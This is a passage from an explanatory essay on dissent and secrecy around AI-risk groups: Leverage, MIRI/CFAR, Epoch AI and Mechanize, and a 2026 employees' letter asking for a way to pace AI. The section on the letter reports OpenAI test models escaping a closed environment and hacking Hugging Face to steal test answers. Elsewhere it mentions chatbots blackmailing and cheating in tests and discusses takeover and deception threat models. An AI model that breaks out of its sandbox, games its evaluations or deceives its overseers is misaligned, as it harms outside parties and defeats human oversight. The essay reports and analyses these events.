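By 2023 Leverage Research had become less conciliatory. It accepted that Curzi had suffered but disputed her account "on much of the substance and implication". It preferred a much longer essay by Cathleen, its former head of operations, who defended the project even though Leverage counts her among those who had very negative experiences.

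Leverage and its critics still disagree about whether debugging was compulsory. Leverage's representative said nobody ever had to do it. The critics replied that individual trainers made it clearly expected, whatever the official policy was. The official policy probably doesn't matter very much if the person offering to examine your mind also has a say in your funding.

### An agreement not to speak badly

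From 2012, Leverage restricted what its staff could reveal. Until 2016, they needed permission to publish anything long online, though Leverage says it granted most requests. It said the secrecy was meant to protect people's privacy and stop anyone from misusing powerful psychological techniques.

When the project closed, Anders asked departing members to sign an agreement about sharing information. Curzi described it as an unofficial non-disclosure agreement in which people promised not to talk badly about Leverage. It relied on social pressure, not on the courts, and nobody stood to lose equity by refusing. Curzi refused, and wrote that Anders asked her at least three times, telling her each time that everybody else had signed. Matt Fallshaw, who handled the inquiry for Leverage, later wrote in an email that just over half of the people he was writing to had signed. At least one other person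 had also declined. If Curzi remembers correctly, what Anders told her was untrue, though he may not have known it.

A promise like this, which forbids only criticism, distorts what outsiders learn more than a promise of complete silence would. Outsiders hear from people who were satisfied but can't know how many were not. One reader of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* said he would mind the agreement much less if it forbade praise and criticism equally.

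At Leverage, though, some former staff who were satisfied also kept quiet. A former employee wrote anonymously that a friend had taken the lack of any public defence by former staff to mean that they agreed with the critics. The employee had liked much of the work but had stayed silent for fear of hostility from other rationalists. Another commenter had seen people connected with Leverage ostracised at social events. Outsiders therefore could not safely take silence as evidence of either agreement with the critics or support for Leverage.

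### What Taylor described at MIRI and CFAR

Taylor had turned down a job at Google and taken lower pay to work at MIRI, where she did research that she still regards as some of her best. She wrote that, in 2017, MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to think human-level AI was much closer than they had believed, and that MIRI then became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, in case someone had to admit to having a secret project. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

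Taylor doubted AI was so near and thought people should be able to discuss the question openly. Others put a good deal of effort into changing her mind. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, because serious public discussion of it might make AI come sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed, she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument.

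In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic breakdown after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months. During the breakdown she believed that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She asked whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post might destroy the world.

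Several of her claims combine something she saw or heard with an interpretation of it, and the replies mostly dispute the interpretation.

| What Taylor saw or heard | What she inferred | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, objected that a critic was making a MIRI employee "downvote Eliezer in his head" | The community needed everyone to agree on one leader | Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because the critic prompted only downvotes |
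| A CFAR instructor said yes when she asked if the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk | CFAR's plan was the same as Leverage's | Salamon said that some people had this plan but that people usually accepted each other as they were |
| Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, often said that the world needed a plan for surviving AI, possibly one in which a small group took control | MIRI had a plan to save the world, as Leverage did | Soares said that the group need not be MIRI and that this was only an example of a plan |
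| At least three other people in the circle entered psychiatric hospitals, one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time | The culture around MIRI and CFAR contributed | Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a different influence |

Taylor criticized MIRI, but she wrote that ordinary companies also damage their employees, and that she wasn't sorry to have chosen MIRI over Google. She had doubts about the timing of AI and the conduct of the leaders, but she always thought the problem MIRI worked on was important.

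### The replies from MIRI and CFAR, and a rival explanation

Soares answered that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. He was reluctant to criticise her post because other former staff might then expect criticism if they complained. This is an unusually considerate reply from an employer, and it means MIRI and Taylor disagree much less about what happened than about why it happened.

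CFAR's staff disagreed more with a pseudonymous commenter who made harsher claims, such as that working there cut people off from old friends. One former employee said that his friendships outside the community had only grown stronger while he was at CFAR. Another person from CFAR called several of the claims flatly false and said that many others contained some truth but badly distorted it. Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR and hadn't much enjoyed either job was very confident that the psychological harm at Leverage had been more widespread than at either organization, and of a different kind.

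Around this time CFAR also invited current and former staff to an event to try to identify what had gone wrong there, especially anything people had kept hidden. Its former curriculum director declined, saying that he could not make himself believe he would be welcome or safe, and that this was a fact about him and not about the event. An organisation can therefore sincerely invite criticism and still not hear from the people with the most to say.

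Alexander's comment on Taylor's post changed many readers' view of the post. He argued that the people who had become psychotic were linked by a group around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and later turned against it, rather than by MIRI or CFAR. He said the group taught people that society, including MIRI, was corrupt and traumatising, encouraged them to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from getting psychiatric treatment. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

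Alexander later spoke to Vassar, who rejected the explanation, and Alexander added a correction. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist community, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people there, though he may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread through the group and done harm, which Vassar continued to deny.

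Some of Taylor's account supports Alexander, since she had taken psychedelics and had been working with Vassar. But the two explanations are compatible. A person who already fears that a careless blog post could end the world may be more easily frightened by the idea that everyone around her is corrupt. The pseudonymous commenter also claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR became psychotic without having listened to Vassar's arguments. The person from CFAR replied that they didn't know who these people could be. Nobody knows how many people belonged to the circle, so nobody can say whether four hospitalisations were more than expected by chance.

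Taylor also pointed out that rationalists had mocked Leverage for believing that people could plant harmful things in each other's minds, yet some of them were now saying that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward".

Another reader suggested a more ordinary explanation. Many people in the community thought of themselves as good because they believed they were helping to save the world from AI. If someone persuaded them that the work was a sham, they might conclude that they were bad people, and several of those who broke down had described themselves as evil. Nobody has tested this idea, but it would help explain why doubting the mission could hurt so much more here than at an ordinary company.

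Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), describes how Alexander's comment affected her post's reception. The post had a score above 200 before he commented. By December its score had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Readers may have had good reason to change their votes, since he offered relevant information. But his comment was about the cause of the breakdowns and hardly addressed her description of MIRI's secrecy.

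### When the evidence is too dangerous to share

In November 2018, more than a year after Taylor left, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new research private unless it specifically decided to publish it. MIRI feared that its ideas might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas freely, without worrying about whether they would be safe to share.

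This is a respectable argument, and physicists kept papers on nuclear fission out of the journals in 1940 for much the same reason. The policy did not stop all staff from talking freely. A year later, Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* and said he generally wouldn't run his answers past anyone else at MIRI.

But secrecy of this kind makes it hard for a doubter to check whether the danger is real. A researcher who is unsure that human-level AI is near might ask a confident colleague why he believes it. If he has seen a secret result, he can't show it to her, so she can't tell whether he has seen one or just assumes that somebody else has. Everyone in the office could be confident because of evidence that none of them has. The researcher can then judge the claim only by the standing of the people who make it, which is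 more or less what Taylor was told to do when someone compared her with Yudkowsky.

A nonprofit can keep the details of a new algorithm secret and still let its staff argue in public about when AI will arrive. Taylor complained that people at and around MIRI treated even this general discussion as dangerous. She later published work on AI forecasting much like the post she had given up, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

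Outsiders had even less evidence to judge by. Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but nobody without access could confirm or refute that. At the end of 2020 Soares reported that the main research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's priority. They deserve credit for saying so, but donors and other researchers had to take their word for the failure, as they had earlier for the programme's promise. Taylor's and Curzi's 2021 accounts didn't help outsiders judge the research, because they described how people had treated each other and disclosed no technical findings about AI.

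### MIRI's leaders change their minds

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and 2024. Its leaders had concluded that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the best remaining hope was to persuade governments to halt development of the most advanced systems. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

That left little room for its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Taylor had worked on similar problems. MIRI and the team parted ways in 2024, apparently without a public quarrel, and MIRI built up a new group to research how governments could enforce limits on AI.

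At MIRI, the leaders rather than the staff had stopped believing in the earlier strategy, and the people who left were those still doing the work MIRI had hired them to do. Their departures would still have raised the staff's average belief in the new strategy. The researchers could stop fitting in without changing their minds about anything, and as far as outsiders can tell, they were as worried about AI as the people who stayed.

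## Epoch AI and Mechanize: researchers who came to favour faster automation

In April 2025 three researchers who had worked at the nonprofit Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work as soon as possible. They were Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch. Donors worried about an AI catastrophe had paid for most of Epoch's research, and some people who shared that worry felt betrayed.

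### A research group that many took for a safety group

Epoch AI measures and tries to forecast AI progress. Its staff study how quickly developers are scaling up their models and what might stop them, and they write benchmarks, sets of problems for comparing models. In a report on 2022, the year it was founded, Epoch said it wanted to "enable better governance" of the economic changes that advanced AI might bring.

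Epoch AI's first large grant, of $1.96 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI". According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the foundation had given it about $13.3 million by the end of March 2025. Epoch also raised money and advertised jobs on effective altruism's main online forum, so readers could reasonably assume that its staff shared their fears about advanced AI.

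But Epoch had never promised that they did, and its research was useful to anyone who wanted to build AI faster. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI down for more than two years. In January 2025 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, publicly called slowing down a mistake.

The three founders may never have held the beliefs their critics accused them of abandoning. Sevilla is a better example of someone who changed his mind. He said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the danger as he learned more. He stayed at Epoch despite doubting the premise of AI safety work.

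### Why the founders think catastrophe is unlikely

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems strange goals that nobody intended, and that a powerful enough system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

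Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children and ended up with people who love ice cream. The founders think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. The founders liken this to how a brain learns. For example, we can predict fairly well that a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

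The founders also reject the book's evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which chatbots blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or praised Hitler, and take these as signs of alien motives. The founders reply that such faults are rare and resemble human failings. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring, because a system far more powerful than any person could do terrible harm with human motives.

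Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. The founders reply that the same argument could apply to a colleague who brings in homemade cookies, since they might be poisoned. They think we should not believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. But we trust the colleague partly because we have known many others, and we have no such experience yet with machines that could overpower humanity.

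The disagreement is mostly about whether developers can learn from their mistakes in time. According to the book, they get one try, because a system able to kill everyone must be safe when it first gains that ability. The founders expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to control but cannot take over, and in which developers find and fix problems. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of patching.

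This would work if dangerous systems misbehave clumsily before they can win, but developers will see nothing to fix in a system that behaves well until it is strong enough. The founders call this second possibility unfalsifiable. They are right that it is very hard to test in advance, but it could still be true. They also direct their essay against the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Someone could accept every argument in it, still put the chance of disaster at 5%, and consider that reason enough not to hurry.

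### Why they want to go faster

The founders also think that nobody can prevent full automation. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives mostly historical evidence for this. In 1886, two men independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. If inventions appear soon after they become possible, one company's restraint changes little. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but the founders think societies won't give up one that brings an overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons.

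However, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so governments have limited even those. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. The founders concede that barriers can delay a technology, which is most of what their opponents want, since delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. And if other companies would soon do the same work anyway, Mechanize can take little credit for the benefits.

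So the case for speed depends on whether automation is good. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted that automation would probably make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but would make most people much richer. People would live on investments, rents and government payments. The founders compared this to Qatar, where citizens are about 6% of the workforce and live very comfortably off an economy staffed by migrants. They calculated that if automation multiplied American output and tax revenue by ten, the government could pay every adult a pension of more than $150,000 a year. They also argued that automating sooner would be better because new medicines could save people who are alive now.

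Six months earlier, Besiroglu had told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be worth more in jobs that AI could not do. That is plausible while automation is partial, but Mechanize aims for full automation.

The founders admit that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve". They consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, whose governments have spent a growing share of national income on welfare for a century, but they say much less about everyone else. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that governments treat citizens well partly because they need their labour, and that rulers who no longer need it may not treat them well. The comparison with Qatar, whose citizens control the country, works only if people keep control of the machines. The argument for prosperity therefore depends on the argument about safety being right.

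### Charges of betrayal

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded to the launch by writing to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." It also reported that another critic took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to the labs' work on more capable models. Epoch publicly wished the founders luck, though one of its directors joked about getting just what they had wanted for their birthday, according to *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025).

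The more serious accusation was that the founders had taken money meant for AI safety and used the results to speed up automation. Barnett denied it, saying that nobody had given him funds earmarked for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had its own investors, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks, data or tools. He thought it absurd that a past donor to his employer should have a permanent claim on his opinions. One critic pointed out that the word "meaningful" still allowed some use of Epoch's work, but nobody produced evidence that he had misused anything.

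Mechanize's founders left Epoch with skills, reputations and a good understanding of where AI was heading, as people do when they leave most jobs. Besiroglu is more open to criticism than Barnett because he co-founded Epoch, and a co-founder helps tell donors what an organisation is for. Barnett was an employee whose views anyone could look up, and several people who opposed Mechanize said it was unreasonable to call him a traitor.

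Barnett still considered himself an effective altruist, but he complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in the movement. He compared some of his treatment to a cult's, though he later said he would avoid that sort of language. Former members of MIRI and Leverage had described a similar pressure to believe, but Barnett already had a company and investors, so the disapproval did him little harm.

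### Sevilla's reply

Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch, where he thought he could do more good than at a lab. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover. He worried more that a few people might gain too much power, or that humanity might gradually lose influence. On balance, he wanted AI to develop faster.

He also said that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family, and that a ten-year delay might matter a great deal to his older relatives. He would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the risk of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then, but he didn't think the world faced that choice.

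Some readers objected that a person whose work affects everybody should be impartial, as a politician should. Others answered that the director of a research group can hardly speed up AI for his own relatives alone, so he was just giving people alive now more weight than future generations. The second reading seems fairer. It also means that more research would not settle the whole dispute, because two people could agree that the risk is 15% and still disagree about whether to wait.

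Sevilla insisted that his opinions were not Epoch's and that his staff held a range of views. Epoch now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and says its staff are split. The departures don't appear to have changed Epoch's hiring or research.

### What became of Mechanize

Mechanize builds practice environments for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes simulated workplaces with email, chat and code editors, where an agent tries a task, earns a reward or a penalty, and tries again. Besiroglu compared building them to "creating a very boring video game". The company began with programming, and frontier labs use its environments to train and test their coding models, according to its job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern*.

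According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, investors including Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026. A month later Mechanize published a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write software that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was negotiating in August a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for technology and staff from Mechanize, a company of about 35 people. Under the terms being discussed, Google would license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, while Mechanize would continue to exist and own the technology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn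 profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The final price is not public.

In 2025, Barnett expected that automating every computer-based job would take 10 to 20 years, while his co-founders expected it to take 20 to 30. Google could evidently want better coding models without sharing their whole vision.

Outsiders learned a good deal from the departures about opinions at Epoch, but nothing new about the dangers of any model. The departures may even have reduced what the public learns. The three had published their measurements of AI progress while at Epoch, but Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reported that at Mechanize they worked with leading labs under confidentiality agreements that kept them from naming even their customers.

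### Does a research body need staff who doubt the danger?

Sevilla's best argument for employing people who disagree is that the people who use Epoch's work also disagree. He pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays about the race to build superhuman AI, both rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he agrees with neither. If everyone at Epoch feared catastrophe, a sceptic could suspect them of choosing the most frightening assumptions. A colleague who expects the opposite answer has a reason to look for errors before publication.

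How much researchers' beliefs matter depends on the question they are studying. Anyone can check a benchmark score if the researchers publish their methods, whatever they believe. Forecasting when AI will automate most jobs involves far more judgment, and so does choosing what to study. Disagreement among staff is a useful safeguard there but not an essential one, because a like-minded group can still earn trust by publishing its data and having outsiders with other views criticise its drafts.

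Disagreement among staff also doesn't remove financial incentives. One effective altruist worried that optimists about AI could easily find lucrative work that depended on their not changing their minds. At the reported price, the Google deal came to more than $40 million per Mechanize employee, though investors would presumably take a share. Pessimists can also earn well, since labs hire safety researchers, but few investors will pay billions for a forecast that AI should slow down. Epoch itself sells services to AI companies and holds AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses both, and readers need to know about them at least as much as about which staff believe in doom.

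Three of Epoch's optimists have left, which could also make it look less neutral by narrowing the range of views among its staff. To maintain that range, an organisation has to continue recruiting people with different views.

### May donors require agreement?

A donor can fairly require an organisation to do the work it promised. For a campaign group, that work includes holding a position. One commenter imagined a progressive group that moves towards the centre but keeps spending progressives' money. Most people would say it owes those donors an explanation, and perhaps a refund. Epoch did the work it had promised, which was to provide information.

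Requiring researchers to believe that AI is dangerous would defeat the purpose of paying them. If a drug company funded only scientists who already thought its drug worked, people would learn little from their reports that it did. Likewise, a donor who wants to know how dangerous AI is should want research that could have reached a different conclusion.

Donors can still ask to be told when an organisation changes direction. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, long enough that its leaders' views could change before they spent it. Commenters suggested returning unspent money in such cases, or making shorter grants, but an organisation that must seek renewal every few months has a strong motive to agree with its funder. Telling donors about the change and letting them decide whether to give again seems a better compromise.

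Governments sometimes restrict what officials may do for a limited time after leaving office, partly to avoid suspicion that they used their position for private gain. A donor could ask for a similar rule, such as barring senior staff from selling training data to the labs they used to assess for a year after they leave. The rule would not restrict what they believe. It would put off some good candidates, though, and it would have to apply equally to a researcher worried about AI risk who wanted to join a lab's safety team.

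Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have become warier of funding forecasters with unorthodox views, though one critic feared that Mechanize would have that effect on donors. It gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, a grant it had probably decided on beforehand. In October 2026, a year and a half after the departures and with Sevilla's opinions on record, it gave another $22.7 million, more than in Epoch's first three years combined.

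## The July 2026 letter: more than a thousand lab employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. In most of the earlier cases, doubters had argued with their leaders. This time Anthropic's chief executive signed, OpenAI helped with the wording, and both companies endorsed the statement, so it is hard to tell how many signatories were doubters.

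### An OpenAI test that reached another company

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, but they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and the other was a more capable model used only for research. Altman called the attack "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

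Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to one of OpenAI's own tests, and had already told law enforcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI could therefore hardly have kept this very serious incident quiet, and the public learned about it without a whistleblower. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have found out only if the company or one of its employees chose to speak.

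Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Both companies soon published longer accounts. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI has promised to pause development at that level until it has better controls, but it did not confirm that it had reached that level. It did shut down the research model, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

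### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, each generation might build the next one faster, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. The signatories thought society might "need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

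The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They also didn't specify the tools for slowing down. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, used "pacing" to mean influencing when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of capability. At a minimum, this would require an agreed way to measure capability and a way to check that nobody was secretly training a more capable system.

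The statement doesn't accuse any employer or mention Hugging Face or human extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that it was soft-pedalling. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He is probably right, but a signature reveals less about what the signer thinks when people with very different views can sign the same sentence.

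### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the number of signatures from each company on the first evening with the number of employees it had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
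| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google row is especially imprecise because some signatories work in other parts of the company. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the public list, shows 62 signatories from Meta that day. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Senior people were much more likely to sign than employees overall. Those who signed included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and three other co-founders of Anthropic; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

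Jan Leike and William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, signed as Anthropic employees. Sofia Liguori signed as a Google employee, three months before she resigned in protest. A signature doesn't show whether someone has stopped believing in their lab's mission, because the signers included both Liguori, who had, and Amodei, who runs a lab and presumably still believes in its mission.

Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, including many at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed by name. They may have feared their managers or just wanted to avoid reporters and online abuse. Still, signing openly had evidently become easier since 2024, when all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" stayed anonymous. Most of the OpenAI signatories in 2026 gave their names.

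### Making private worry public

Several signatories hoped that signing together would make their worries common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. An engineer at Google may be worried, and suspect that engineers at OpenAI are too, without knowing whether they realise that she is. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner of Google thought that "coordination becomes possible" once people at the various labs, in China as well as the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

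Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the labs want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But a lab whose leaders fear disaster more than defeat may be in a different position. In the table below, a lab's leaders prefer outcomes with higher numbers. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

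| What the leaders care about most | Their choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Winning | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding disaster | Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Avoiding disaster | Race | 3 | 1 |

Leaders who most want to win will race in either case, and learning that their rivals are worried makes racing more tempting. Only an outside authority that can check and punish them will change their choice. Leaders who most want to avoid disaster would rather slow down, but only if they trust the rival to do the same, so common knowledge could help them. The statement gives them some reason to trust one another, but not much, because a company can easily support a request that commits it to nothing.

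The letter made it common knowledge that more than a thousand lab employees wanted the option to slow down, but the published comments show that signers disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed or wise. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a carefully planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

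The letter still gave politicians new information. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many people outside the labs think "the capabilities might be marketing", while people inside are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes talks to policymakers said such letters give them political cover to act.

### Handing the decision to Washington

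Another reader noted that employees' letters usually work by putting pressure on management, as OpenAI staff did when they demanded Altman's return. The 2026 signatories put no pressure on their managers, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. The signatories were using what Hirschman calls voice, but they addressed it to a government rather than to their employers.

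Critics called this a way of avoiding responsibility. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, summed up the message as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The AI Daily Brief pointed out that the co-founders and chief scientists who signed could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition themselves. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep newer competitors out.

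Some of the comments fit this reading. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI strongly agreed with his employer that "democratic processes", and not each lab for itself, should determine how fast AI advances. An executive can easily endorse this, because the lab can carry on until the government acts. Schulman, by contrast, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation now, saying the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Swante Scholz of Google came closest to accusing an employer, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

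Someone who trains models at OpenAI can't slow the industry by stopping work, so it's reasonable for them to ask the government for help. A chief executive has less of an excuse, because a lab can stop alone, at least briefly. OpenAI had just paused some of its own work after the Hugging Face incident. Competition also can't explain every kind of inaction. Wolfe wanted more openness about how labs train their most advanced models and use them internally, and OpenAI could publish much of that without waiting for China or anyone else.

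Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of lobbying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, who had signed the statement, admitted that "right now we don't have one".

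### How the companies and the government responded

OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman also discussed pacing with the White House and wanted the government to control the tools and the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

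This looks like absorbed dissent, except that the signatories had asked their employers for nothing, so the employers had nothing to refuse. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is in a stranger position. In early September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model at the time, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If even the chief scientist can publish such a warning without obviously changing the company's course, a junior researcher can't expect much from signing a milder one.

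The government was already slowing down individual products. That summer it had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. On 4 August, a week after the statement, the White House met AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026). The same day, five Democratic senators complained that its standards were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Three days later, many details were still confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

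The signatories were worried about AI that labs use internally to build more AI, so reviewing models before release would not meet their request. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, "beyond independent scrutiny".

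Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." The signatories had asked for tools rather than a pause, and one purpose of such tools would be to check whether China was pausing too. Lifland and colleagues also argued that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to copy or steal. In September, Amodei published an essay on slowing down, and Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

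There is no public report of a company punishing anyone for signing. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement, so they had little reason to punish staff who signed it, and the absence of reports is weak evidence of how they treat employees who criticise them by name. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed, criticised both companies by name when he resigned in September, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly".

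## Anthropic in 2026: a resignation that senior colleagues endorsed

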